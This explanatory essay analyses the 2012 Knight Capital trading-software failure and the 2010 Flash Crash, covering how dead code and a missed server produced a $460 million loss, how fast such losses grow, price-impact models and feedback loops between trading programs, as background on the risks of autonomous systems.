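# Knight Capital and other automated trading failures as evidence on how fast autonomous systems can lose

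## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Group was an American stock-trading firm based in Jersey City, New Jersey. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges caused it to buy and sell hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had asked it to trade. The fault ran for about 45 minutes, visible to the market and Knight's own staff, and cost the firm about $460 million. Knight needed a rescue within the week and merged with a competitor within a year.

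Knight's losses are one example of how much an automated system can lose before somebody stops it. The same question arises for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take sequences of actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Whether Knight's numbers apply to agents depends on what kind of system failed and how, so the failure is worth describing in detail.

The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The order settled the SEC's case against Knight's brokerage subsidiary. Knight consented to it without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested in a contested hearing, but there seems little reason to doubt them on the mechanics. Knight's own statements from August 2012 are much less detailed, but they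 also trace the episode to newly installed trading software and many erroneous orders.

### Market makers, routers and positions

Knight was mainly a market maker, which the SEC's *Market Maker* (2000) defines as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a given stock continuously at prices it quotes publicly. Someone who wants to sell 100 shares immediately then doesn't have to wait for a buyer. The market maker buys them at, say, $19.99 (its bid) and hopes to sell them shortly afterwards at $20.01 (its offer), earning two cents a share. Until it sells them, its own money is at risk.

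Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, describes automated quantitative models that carried out the vast majority of its market making with the firm's own capital. The SEC estimated that Knight's trading, for itself and for customers, made up roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. Many of the orders came from private individuals through online brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. It was therefore normal for Knight's computers to trade thousands of shares without a person approving each trade.

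An order router is a program that takes an order and finds somewhere to carry it out. An American stock trades at many venues at once, including exchanges and private trading systems, and often no single venue has enough shares on offer at a good price to complete a customer's order. Knight's router, called SMARS, therefore split the customer's order, the *parent order*, into smaller *child orders* that it sent out to trading venues. When a venue matches a child order with somebody willing to take the other side, the trade is called an execution, or fill. A router has to keep a running total of its fills to determine when the parent order is complete, and Knight's router lost that total.

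*Stock Purchases and Sales*, a page on the SEC's website for investors, explains long and short positions. A firm with a *long* position owns the stock and loses money if the price falls. A firm with a *short* position has sold stock it did not own, usually by borrowing the shares, and has to buy them back later, so it loses money if the price rises. For example, a firm that sells 100 borrowed shares at $20 and buys them back at $22 loses $200. A firm's *net position* in a stock is its purchases minus its sales, so a firm that has bought 500 shares and sold 300 is net long 200.

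### The fault

The fault began with Power Peg, a piece of code in SMARS. It sent child orders to fill a parent order, while a counting function added up the shares filled. Once the total reached the size of the parent order, the code stopped sending child orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its live trading servers, where other parts of the system could still call it.

In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. They did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If Power Peg ran again, it would send child orders without being able to detect when it had sent enough, but nothing set it running for seven years.

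The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) then started a programme for small investors. The SEC approved it as a pilot on 3 July 2012, and NYSE Euronext, the exchange's owner, planned to open it on 1 August. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012), the SEC's approval of the plan, describes a new class of trading firms that could offer these investors prices slightly better than the best displayed at the exchange, through orders that other traders could not see. Knight's annual report lists the programme among the developments that might take market share from it. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

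Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag for it. The flag is a yes-or-no marker that travels with an order and determines which code handles it. "Yes" had meant Power Peg in the old software, but it meant the NYSE programme in the new software. This works only if every server has the new software, because a server with the old software will start Power Peg when it receives an order marked "yes".

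SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time over successive days, but a technician failed to copy it to the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing software in stages is normally a precaution, because a fault can show up on one machine before it reaches the others. It probably couldn't help here because the programme did not open until 1 August, so orders carrying the flag had presumably not arrived before that morning.

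In its press release, the SEC (2013) counts two critical missteps, the move of the counter in 2005 and the botched installation in 2012. One could as easily count four: Knight left dead code on live machines, broke that code without noticing, reused the flag that triggered it for a new purpose, and missed a server. As far as the SEC's account shows, the disaster required all four. If the counter had stayed in place, Power Peg would have filled the customers' orders in an outdated way and stopped. If Knight had used a new flag, the eighth server would most likely never have started Power Peg. None of these mistakes was unusual, and the oldest had been in the system for nine years.

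That morning, 212 parent orders reached the defective code. Knight had received them before trading began at 9:30 and meant them for the opening auction, the single round of trading that sets a stock's first price of the day. The seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders in rapid succession and kept sending them after the parent orders were full. Another part of Knight's order-handling system registered that they were full, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight had no automatic limit between the router and the market to catch the excess orders. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff spread the fault by removing the new code from the seven working servers.

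### One order, with and without the counter

To see the effect of the missing counter, suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares of a stock trading at about $20, and the router sends child orders of 100 shares each, one after another.

| Fill | Shares bought so far | Router with the counter | Router without the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 200 to go, sends another order | Sends another order |
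| 2nd | 200 | 100 to go, sends another order | Sends another order |
| 3rd | 300 | None to go, stops | Sends another order |
| 4th | 400 | | Sends another order; Knight now owns 100 shares nobody wanted |
| 5th | 500 | | Sends another order; Knight now owns 200 |

The counter stops the buying after three fills, and the customer pays about $6,000. Without it, the customer still gets the 300 shares, which is presumably how Knight could maintain that the erroneous orders had not hurt its clients. Knight has to pay for everything from the fourth fill onwards, because the exchange has matched real sellers with a valid order.

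The SEC counted four million executions across 212 parent orders. That is about 18,900 fills per order, or seven a second for 45 minutes. The average fill was just under 100 shares, so the child orders in the example are about the right size. At that pace, the router in the example would have bought 42,000 shares after one minute, worth about $840,000. After 45 minutes it would have bought 1.89 million shares for nearly $38 million, for a customer who wanted $6,000 worth. These averages surely hide big differences between busy and quiet stocks, but they show how 212 small orders from private investors could turn into a position in the billions.

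If the customer had wanted to sell 300 shares, the same fault would have made the router sell them and then keep selling shares that neither the customer nor Knight owned, leaving Knight short. Whether each unwanted position was long or short depended on what customers had ordered, not on any view about prices. The router kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it was missing, not because it had chosen a goal. Its activity was not hidden, and people at Knight and in the market could see the orders and fills.

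### The position Knight was left with

By about 10:15 Knight had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, in over 4 million executions. It was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. The SEC's press release gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement order, the better source, refers to millions of orders and 4 million executions.

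Early press reports tended to leave out Knight's short positions. In the New York Times article *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, Popper (2012) wrote that the firm lost the money when it sold the stocks it had accidentally bought at prices its own buying had pushed up. That describes the long positions fairly. Knight had the reverse problem with its short positions, because it had sold shares it didn't have and needed to buy them back.

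Knight's unwanted long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion. Its shareholders' equity, meaning its assets minus its debts, had been $1.4 billion the previous September. The two sides partly offset each other. If the whole market had fallen that afternoon, Knight would have lost money on its long positions and gained nearly as much on its short ones. But this did not protect Knight from the cost of closing the positions. It had to sell what it had just bought and buy back what it had just sold, in stocks where its own orders had been moving the price against it.

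Some of those moves were very large. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported for the Associated Press that shares in Wizzard Software, a small company, went above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Wizzard was an extreme case, and one of only six stocks in which the exchange later cancelled trades, according to The Trade, a trade publication. Knight's trades in the other stocks stood, and by the next day it had traded out of the entire position. It lost about $460 million on $6.65 billion of positions, or roughly seven cents on the dollar, so the size of the loss reflected the size of the positions rather than a collapse in the value of the shares.

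### Why the loss has three figures

Accounts of the case put the loss at $440 million, $461.1 million or "over $460 million". The figures differ more because of dates and bookkeeping than because of any dispute.

The earliest figure for the loss is also the lowest. On 2 August, the day after the fault, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced a realised pre-tax loss of approximately $440 million. "Realised" means that Knight had already closed the positions, so the figure did not depend on an estimate of what they might sell for. The company repeated the figure in a quarterly filing a week later. The first news reports around the world used it, and later accounts still do.

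In October, Knight Capital Group's statement of its third-quarter results, *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, put the cost higher, at $461.1 million, including $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees connected with the event. The trading loss was $17.6 million more than the $440 million reported in August, and the October statement does not explain why. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* treated the August figure as an estimate that the company had since replaced, which is probably the right way to read it.

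The third figure comes from the SEC, whose October 2013 order puts the loss at "over $460 million" in one paragraph and at $460 million in another. The SEC seems to have rounded the total Knight gave in October 2012, although it describes the money as a loss on the positions, and the trading loss alone was slightly lower. Knight's annual report gives a fourth figure, $468.1 million. The trading loss was still $457.6 million, but legal and professional costs had reached about $10.5 million by the end of 2012. About $460 million is a fair figure for what the fault cost.

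Coverage from that October also gives two other loss figures, which measure different things. Knight's net loss for the quarter, for the whole company and after tax benefits, was $389.9 million. The loss attributable to ordinary shareholders was $764.3 million. Wagner's report attributes all of this second figure to the software glitch, which is loosely true, but close to half of it, $373.4 million, was a non-cash accounting entry that reflected how cheaply Knight had to sell new shares to survive. A further $143 million, before tax, was a write-down of goodwill and other intangible assets, also non-cash.

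### Rescue, merger and penalty

Knight's shares fell 32 percent on the day of the fault and another 63 percent the next day, closing at $2.58. The fall was a symptom of other firms' shrinking willingness to trade with Knight and lend to it, which a market maker depends on every day. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems After August 1* (2012) reproduces the company's quarterly filing of 9 August, in which Knight conceded that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business.

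Knight said in the same filing that its brokerage subsidiaries had at all times met their net capital requirements, the minimum liquid funds a broker must hold. The SEC later wrote of "significant net capital problems". Both statements can be true, because a firm can come close to the minimum without falling below it, but the SEC's wording suggests more serious trouble that week than Knight's does.

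On Monday 6 August, before the market opened, a group of financial firms put $400 million into Knight. Jefferies had devised the deal and invested alongside Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Financial and TD Ameritrade. They received preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary ones at $1.50 each, well under the market price. Full conversion would give them about 267 million shares and 73 percent of the company, leaving the existing owners with about a quarter. The exchange's rules would normally have required a shareholder vote for an issue that large. Knight Capital Group (2012) explained in a notice to the market that it had relied on an exception for firms whose survival is at stake, because it might have lost its daily funding while waiting for the vote. After about $40.5 million in fees and other costs, Knight kept $359.5 million of the new money.

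After the rescue, Knight kept trading as an independent company for less than a year. On 19 December 2012 it agreed to merge with Getco, a Chicago market maker that had been one of the August investors. WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital and Getco Complete Transformation to KCG* reports that Getco beat a rival bidder, Virtu Financial. The merger took effect on 1 July 2013 and formed KCG Holdings.

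On 16 October 2013, the SEC charged Knight's brokerage arm with breaking the market access rule, the first case it had brought under that rule. The 2010 rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls against erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short selling, because its router had sent out short sales without marking them as such and nobody had arranged to borrow the shares. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what the fault had cost it, and to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote and installed software, controlled its routers, and responded to problems.

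## How fast the loss grew, and whether it compounded

Knight lost about $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. Popper opened his New York Times article with that rate the day after the fault. The rate is an average, so it is consistent with losing $10 million in the first minute or with losing almost nothing until ten o'clock. That difference matters a lot when deciding how quickly a person or a program has to step in.

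### Positions, losses and capital

A trading fault builds up positions before it produces a loss, and the positions and the loss grow at different speeds. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, counting long and short together. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second. The loss grew much more slowly, at about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, because a firm still owns the shares it buys. Knight lost the difference between its buying and selling prices, about 7 percent of the value of the positions.

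The danger to the firm depended on its capital, which neither rate takes into account. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), its quarterly filing from that August, lists shareholders' equity of $1,497 million on 30 June, a month before the fault. The loss was about 31 percent of that, so at the average rate Knight lost 0.7 percent of its equity every minute. The same loss would have been less than 1 percent of equity at a firm with $50 billion.

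Knight was probably financially weaker than its equity suggests. About $433 million of that equity was goodwill and other intangible assets, which a firm can't sell in an emergency to pay for shares. The loss was 43 percent of the remaining equity. Knight's two main American brokerage subsidiaries, which merged at the end of June, reported net capital of $198.1 million and $93.7 million. The loss was nearly 1.6 times their combined total, which would have covered less than half an hour of losses at the average rate. Knight didn't necessarily use up that capital, since it took the loss over two days and the group had other funds, but the comparison helps explain the doubts about its survival.

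The same filing contains a standard measure of market risk that would have missed most of the danger. At the end of June, Knight held $2.10 billion of long positions and $1.67 billion of short positions in the normal course of business. It estimated that a 10 percent fall in prices would cost it $41.9 million, because gains on the short positions would offset most of the losses on the long ones. The same calculation for the unwanted positions of 1 August, which were net long by $350 million, gives a loss of $35 million, but Knight lost 13 times that. The calculation assumes that all prices move together, so it leaves out the price moves that a firm's own orders cause.

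### Three ways a loss can grow

Some faults lose money at a steady rate, so the total loss grows linearly. If a program overpays by $15 on every trade and makes the same number of trades each minute, it will have lost twice as much after ten minutes as after five.

A loss grows faster than that if more units fail as time passes. Suppose each of eight servers loses money at the same rate once it fails. If one server is faulty for 20 minutes and then all eight are faulty for 25 minutes, the first period adds 20 server-minutes of loss and the second adds 200, or 91 percent of the total. Something like this happened at Knight when its staff spread the fault to the seven working servers. The SEC's order gives no time for that step, so the 20 minutes in the example are invented. Eight servers would not necessarily lose eight times as much as one, because the loss also depended on how many customer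 orders reached each server.

A loss can also speed up when only one unit is faulty, because a trader's own orders move the price against the trader. This effect is called price impact. A router that keeps buying one stock uses up the cheapest shares on offer and has to pay more for the next ones, so its total cost grows faster than the number of shares it buys. How much faster depends on how strongly prices respond to large orders, which researchers have measured in many markets.

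### The square-root law of price impact

Most of these studies look at large orders that a trader splits into pieces, as Knight's router did. They call the whole order a metaorder, which means the same as a parent order. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) gives the usual finding, that an order for Q shares moves the price by an amount proportional to σ√(Q/V). Here σ is the stock's volatility, or the typical size of its daily price moves, and V is the number of shares the market normally trades in a day. Written as an equation, with I for the price impact as a fraction of the price, the law is:

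I = Yσ√(Q/V)

The constant Y is around one, according to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026). Suppose a $20 stock typically moves 2 percent and trades a million shares a day. With Y equal to one, buying 10,000 shares (1 percent of the day's volume) moves the price by 2 percent × √0.01, which is 0.2 percent, or 4 cents. Buying four times as many shares, 40,000, only doubles the impact, to 8 cents.

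One explanation for the square root, given in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011), is that unusually few shares are available close to the current price. In the version that *The "double" square-root law* (2025) summarises, the number of shares offered at each price is proportional to its distance from the current price. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at one cent above the current price, 200 at two cents, 300 at three and 400 at four. A buyer has to take 100 shares to use up the first price, 300 for the first two, 600 for three and 1,000 for all four. The quantity grows roughly with the square of the price move, so the price move grows roughly with the square root of the quantity. If sellers offered the same number of shares at every price, the impact would grow linearly.

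The law gives the price move at the end of the order. To get the total cost, we need to add up what the buyer pays above the starting price for each share along the way. If the starting price is P, the qth share costs an extra PYσ√(q/V). Adding this up from the first share to the last gives:

C = ∫₀^Q PYσ√(q/V) dq = ⅔ × PYσ × Q^(3/2) / √V

The total extra cost C grows as the quantity to the power 3/2, and the average share costs more than the starting price by two-thirds of the final price move. In the example, 10,000 shares cost about $267 more than at the starting price, while 40,000 shares, four times as many, cost about $2,133 more, which is eight times the extra cost.

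The buyer loses this money if the price falls back to its starting level before the buyer can sell. Until then, the position may look profitable. After buying 40,000 shares, the buyer has paid an average of 5.3 cents above the starting price, while the latest price is 8 cents above it, so the position shows a paper profit of about $1,067. Someone watching only profits and losses might not notice this kind of fault until the buying stopped.

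If a faulty router buys at a steady rate and price impact grows as the square root of the quantity bought, the cost grows as time to the power 3/2, compared with the square of time if impact is linear. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) traces the linear model to a theory by the economist Kyle. Impact is close to linear for small orders, but the paper's survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange supports the square root for larger ones.

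### What stopping at 9:35 would have saved

No public record shows Knight's loss minute by minute. The table below works backwards from the final loss of $460 million after 45 minutes along each of the three curves. It assumes that the fault ran at a steady pace and that the cost of exiting a smaller position would have followed the same curve. The figures illustrate how the curves differ and are not estimates of what Knight had lost by each time.

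| Fault stopped at | Linear growth | Power of 3/2 | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:31 | $10 million | $1.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 9:35 | $51 million | $17 million | $6 million |
| 9:45 | $153 million | $89 million | $51 million |
| 10:00 | $307 million | $250 million | $204 million |
| 10:15 | $460 million | $460 million | $460 million |

At 9:35, one-ninth of the 45 minutes had passed. If the loss grew linearly, it had reached a ninth of its final size by then. If it grew as the 3/2 power of time, it had reached a twenty-seventh, and if it grew quadratically, an eighty-first. The choice of curve changes the loss at 9:35 by a factor of nine but has little effect on how much Knight would have saved by stopping then, which ranges from $409 million under linear growth to $454 million under quadratic growth.

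The curves differ more on how much a delay cost late in the episode. Stopping at 10:10 instead of 10:15 would have saved $51 million with linear growth, $74 million with the 3/2 power and $97 million with quadratic growth. If the loss was growing faster than linearly, each minute Knight's staff spent looking for the cause cost more than the minute before.

### Whether the law fits Knight

The square-root law is supported by a lot of evidence, including the Tokyo survey and the confirmation on Apple's shares in *Empirical Confirmation*. *The "double" square-root law* finds evidence, again from Tokyo, that the impact is mechanical, meaning that it comes from the trading itself rather than from other traders suspecting that the buyer knows something. Knight's orders contained no information about the value of any company, but if the impact is mechanical, a faulty router should still move prices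 much as an informed investor does, at least for a while.

The law isn't universal. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) found an exponent of about 0.30 instead of 0.5 on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, for orders that the exchange's own tool had split evenly over time. With that exponent, the total cost would grow as quantity to the power 1.3, and Knight's loss by 9:35 would come to about $26 million.

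A bigger problem is that Knight traded much more aggressively than the investors in these studies. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) limits the law to orders that are neither very fast nor very slow and make up a small part of market volume. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that the law holds reasonably well between about 0.1 and 10 percent of volume. According to the SEC, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of the trading in 75 stocks that moved by more than 5 percent, and more than half of the trading in 37 stocks that moved by more than 10 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies and the SEC may not measure volume over the same period, but Knight looks well outside the normal range.

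The price moves were also too large for the law to explain. With Y equal to one, a stock that typically moves 2 percent a day would move 10 percent only if someone bought 25 times its normal daily volume. Knight seems very unlikely to have bought that much in 37 stocks, although some of them may have typically moved much more than 2 percent a day.

Speed is the most likely reason for the mismatch. Under the square-root law, trading speed hardly affects how far the price moves. In an example from *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, a trader who buys at 0.1 percent of market volume moves the price as far as one who buys the same number of shares at 1 percent. This can't hold at every speed, because other traders need time to offer new shares. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removed features of the market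 one at a time in counterfactual tests and found that the law broke down when the supply of shares wasn't replenished. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), which derives the law from theory, also finds a limit at high frequency beyond which its argument fails.

Replenishment seems to have fallen behind on 1 August. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that the stocks Knight traded heavily became substantially harder to trade without moving the price. If this got worse as the fault went on, Knight's later trades cost more than the law implies, and its loss may have grown faster than the 3/2 power.

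The same study found that stocks in which Knight built large long positions rose by about 4 percent during the fault, and those in which it built large short positions fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal. If Knight's average trade was priced two-thirds of the way through a 4 percent move, as under the square-root law, and Knight got out at normal prices, it would have lost about $177 million on $6.65 billion of positions, well under half of the actual loss. The rest presumably came from bigger moves in the stocks where Knight had its largest positions, the gap between bid and offer prices, and the cost of getting out, including a discount on the sale of the positions. Price impact was a large part of the loss, but the published figures don't show how large.

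### Trading volume minute by minute

The best public evidence on timing comes from trading volume. In a New York Times report from the days after the fault, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced compared that morning's volume on the New York Stock Exchange with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute and 116 percent above by the third. It peaked at 9:58 at about six times the average, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. These figures cover all stocks on the exchange, including the great majority that Knight's fault did not affect.

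The published points are hard to reconcile with a steady pace of trading. If we draw straight lines between them, only about 4 percent of the extra trading took place in the first five minutes, compared with 11 percent at a steady pace. If every extra share cost Knight the same amount, its loss at 9:35 would have been about $18 million. The 3/2 power gives almost the same figure, although the $18 million includes no price impact. With both the slow start in trading and price impact included, the loss at 9:35 would have been less than $4 million.

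We shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. Trading is normally heaviest just after the opening, so 100 percent above average means more shares at 9:32 than at 9:58. The straight lines therefore probably understate the first few minutes. The volume also includes trades by others who were responding to the strange prices. Still, the increase between the first minute and 9:58 is so large that Knight's trading almost certainly sped up, perhaps because the fault reached more servers.

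Given the volume figures, 45 minutes may also be too long a period over which to average the loss. If nearly all of the damage was done by 10:00, Knight lost an average of about $15 million a minute until then, 50% more than the usual figure.

### Nanex's account

The earliest detailed explanation of the fault, from the market data analysis company Nanex, implied that the loss grew linearly. Nanex's first alert described alarms on hundreds of stocks from the 9:30 opening, with several stocks sustaining more than 100 trades a second. After looking closely at trading in Exelon, an electricity company, Nanex concluded that Knight's program was buying at the offer and almost immediately selling at the bid, the reverse of what a market maker tries to do. International Business Times quoted Nanex's estimate that the program lost about 15 cents on each pair of trades in Exelon, 40 times a second.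 A program that repeats the same small loss at a steady rate loses money in proportion to time.

The mechanism is too weak to explain the $460 million loss. Knight traded 397 million shares. If it bought half of those and sold the same shares back, losing 15 cents on each pair, it would have lost about $30 million. It actually lost an average of $1.16 per share traded. Spreads in some other stocks were surely wider than in Exelon, especially at the opening, but to explain the full loss they would have had to average about 15 times Exelon's.

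Knight's final positions also suggest that the router was not repeatedly selling what it had just bought. A program that does that ends up with hardly any net position, and Knight ended up with positions worth $6.65 billion. Divided by all the shares it traded, that is $16.75 a share. If the average share cost about that much, Knight still held or owed nearly everything it had traded. Even at an average price of $50, it would have held or owed about a third. The fault also involved 212 customer orders in 154 stocks, so at least 96 of the stocks had only one customer order each. If the SEC's description of the code is right, the router could only have bought or only have sold in each of those stocks.

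Nanex later published a fuller theory, "The Knightmare Explained", which Durden reproduced for the financial website Zero Hedge. Nanex proposed that Knight had accidentally released a program it used in its laboratory to test new market-making software. On this theory, the program sent waves of buy and sell orders and didn't track its net position, because the laboratory tests involved no real money. Nanex suggested that two brief drops in trading, at 9:48 and 9:52, occurred when Knight restarted its system, and that someone found the test program and shut it down just before 10:00.

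Fourteen months later, the SEC's order contradicted most of Nanex's theory. Nanex had described a laboratory test program, installed by mistake, that sent test patterns for less than 30 minutes. According to the SEC, the program was Power Peg, and it ran because Knight had missed a server. The orders came from real customers and continued for about 45 minutes. The SEC's order doesn't mention restarts at 9:48 or 9:52, so that part of the theory remains unconfirmed.

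Nanex was right that the program did not track how much it had traded. Its data on Exelon may also have been accurate, even though its explanation was wrong. Knight could have had both a buy order and a sell order in the stock, or the pattern could have included other firms' trades, since public trade data don't name the buyer or the seller. The drop in volume after 9:58 suggests that Nanex was also right about a large change just before 10:00, even if some erroneous orders continued afterward.

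### Whether "compounding" is the right word

Knight's loss probably compounded for the first half hour, if compounding only means growing faster than in proportion to time. The volume figures suggest that its trading sped up, and the price moves suggest that each additional share became more expensive. This indirect evidence also points to a slowdown after 9:58, when volume fell back towards normal. The 3/2 and quadratic curves keep getting steeper until 10:15, so they probably do not fit the last quarter of an hour.

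Compounding usually suggests compound interest, where each year's interest is added to the sum that earns interest the next year. Knight's router did not work that way, because losing more money or holding larger positions did not make it send more orders. If the loss had doubled every five minutes and reached $460 million by 10:15, it would have been only about $1.8 million at 9:35, and half of it would have come in the last five minutes, when trading on the exchange was almost back to normal. "Accelerating" describes Knight's loss better. For a loss to feed on itself, trades must cause further trades, as can happen when several firms' programs react to one another, and the SEC's order describes no such loop.

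## The Flash Crash of 2010: machines reacting to one another

Two years before Knight's fault, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent in about four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next 15 minutes. No news explains so large a fall and so quick a recovery. Most explanations of this "Flash Crash" involve feedback between trading programs.

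In a feedback loop, one system's actions change what other systems observe, and their responses set off more of the original actions. Stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level, can create such a loop. Suppose many investors have stop orders at $19.90, others at $19.80 and others at $19.70. If a sale pushes the price down to $19.90, it sets off the first batch of orders, and those sales push the price to $19.80 and set off the next batch, even though every order is working exactly as instructed.

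Knight's router, by contrast, repeated its own error regardless of what other firms did. A feedback loop may have no broken part to fix, and testing each program separately may find nothing wrong. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, connects such harms with Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody foresaw.

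### From one sell order to hundreds of stocks

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon, and its holder gained or lost roughly as much as someone who owned $55,000 of the shares in the index.

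*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's description of the trade that began the trouble. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company, which researchers later identified as Waddell & Reed, used a program that set its sales at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

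Traders normally tie sales to volume to avoid moving the price, since heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. As volume rose that afternoon, the fund's program sent more sell orders, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The program finished selling in about 19 minutes. At the average volume of the previous three days, selling 9 percent of volume would have meant about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole order would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes.

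The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold small positions for short periods. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, spreading the selling to the stock market. Meanwhile, standing orders to buy E-minis were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, reports buy orders for about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40 and roughly 1,000 about four minutes later.

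The figures for the last seconds come from the official report, as reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect because the firms were mostly trading with one another. The price fell 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds, and the remaining buy orders shrank to about $58 million.

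Individual stocks reached their worst prices slightly later, after the futures had started to recover. Many of the market makers and other trading firms that Berman's colleagues interviewed had cut back or stopped trading because prices were moving too fast, because they had hit their own limits on positions or losses, or because they suspected their price data were wrong. These decisions were prudent for each firm, but together they left very few buyers.

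Procter & Gamble was down 23 percent at one point. Berman calculated that $25 million of buying at that price would have met the selling, but that much buying didn't come, and a minute later the shares were down 36 percent. Over the next five minutes they rose by more than 25 percent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 within about four minutes.

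### Why a small change in the feedback matters

Suppose a first sale of $100 million lowers the price, and other programs respond by selling *m* times as much. Their sales lower the price again, and the next round of selling is *m* times the size of theirs. After *n* rounds, the total in millions of dollars is:

100 × (1 + m + m² + … + mⁿ⁻¹) = 100 × (1 − mⁿ) / (1 − m)

The formula on the right holds for any *m* except one, where every round is the same size and the total is simply 100*n*.

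| Multiple (*m*) | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $194 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 0.9 | $410 million | $651 million | $878 million | $1,000 million |
| 1.0 | $500 million | $1,000 million | $2,000 million | No limit |
| 1.1 | $611 million | $1,594 million | $5,727 million | No limit |
| 1.2 | $744 million | $2,596 million | $18,669 million | No limit |

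If *m* is below one, each round is smaller than the one before and the total settles at 100 / (1 − m). If *m* is above one, each round is larger and the total keeps growing. Suppose every $100 million of selling lowers the price by 0.1 percent. When *m* is 0.9, the price ends up 1 percent lower. When *m* is 1.1, it is 5.7 percent lower after 20 rounds and falling faster each time. After five rounds, though, the falls are only 0.4 and 0.6 percent, so someone watching the price would have trouble telling a harmless dip from the start of a crash.

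In a real market, *m* changes as trading goes on. Selling ends when the sellers run out or when low prices attract buyers. But when there are fewer buy orders, a sale of a given size moves the price further, which probably sets off more selling. A market can therefore absorb shocks all morning and then fail to absorb a similar one in the afternoon. The E-mini's shrinking stock of buy orders fits this pattern.

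The fund's program could also have created a feedback loop through volume alone, because its own sales added to the volume that determined how much it sold next. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands *k* times, counting the first sale. Selling 1,000 contracts would add 1,000*k* to that minute's volume, and the program would sell 9 percent of that, or 90*k* contracts, in the next minute. Its sales would therefore grow from minute to minute if each contract changed hands a little more than 11 times. The hot-potato trading suggests that contracts were changing hands a lot, but the published figures don't show how much of that trading began with the fund's contracts. The order's fixed size would eventually have ended the loop.

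### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange's Stop Logic function checks whether a chain of stop orders is about to push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction, a little over half a percent. The function checks trades before they happen, so it can prevent them.

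During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange did not match any. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of the day. The pause came at the E-mini's low for the day, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). The contract had fallen 5.1 percent since 2:32, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

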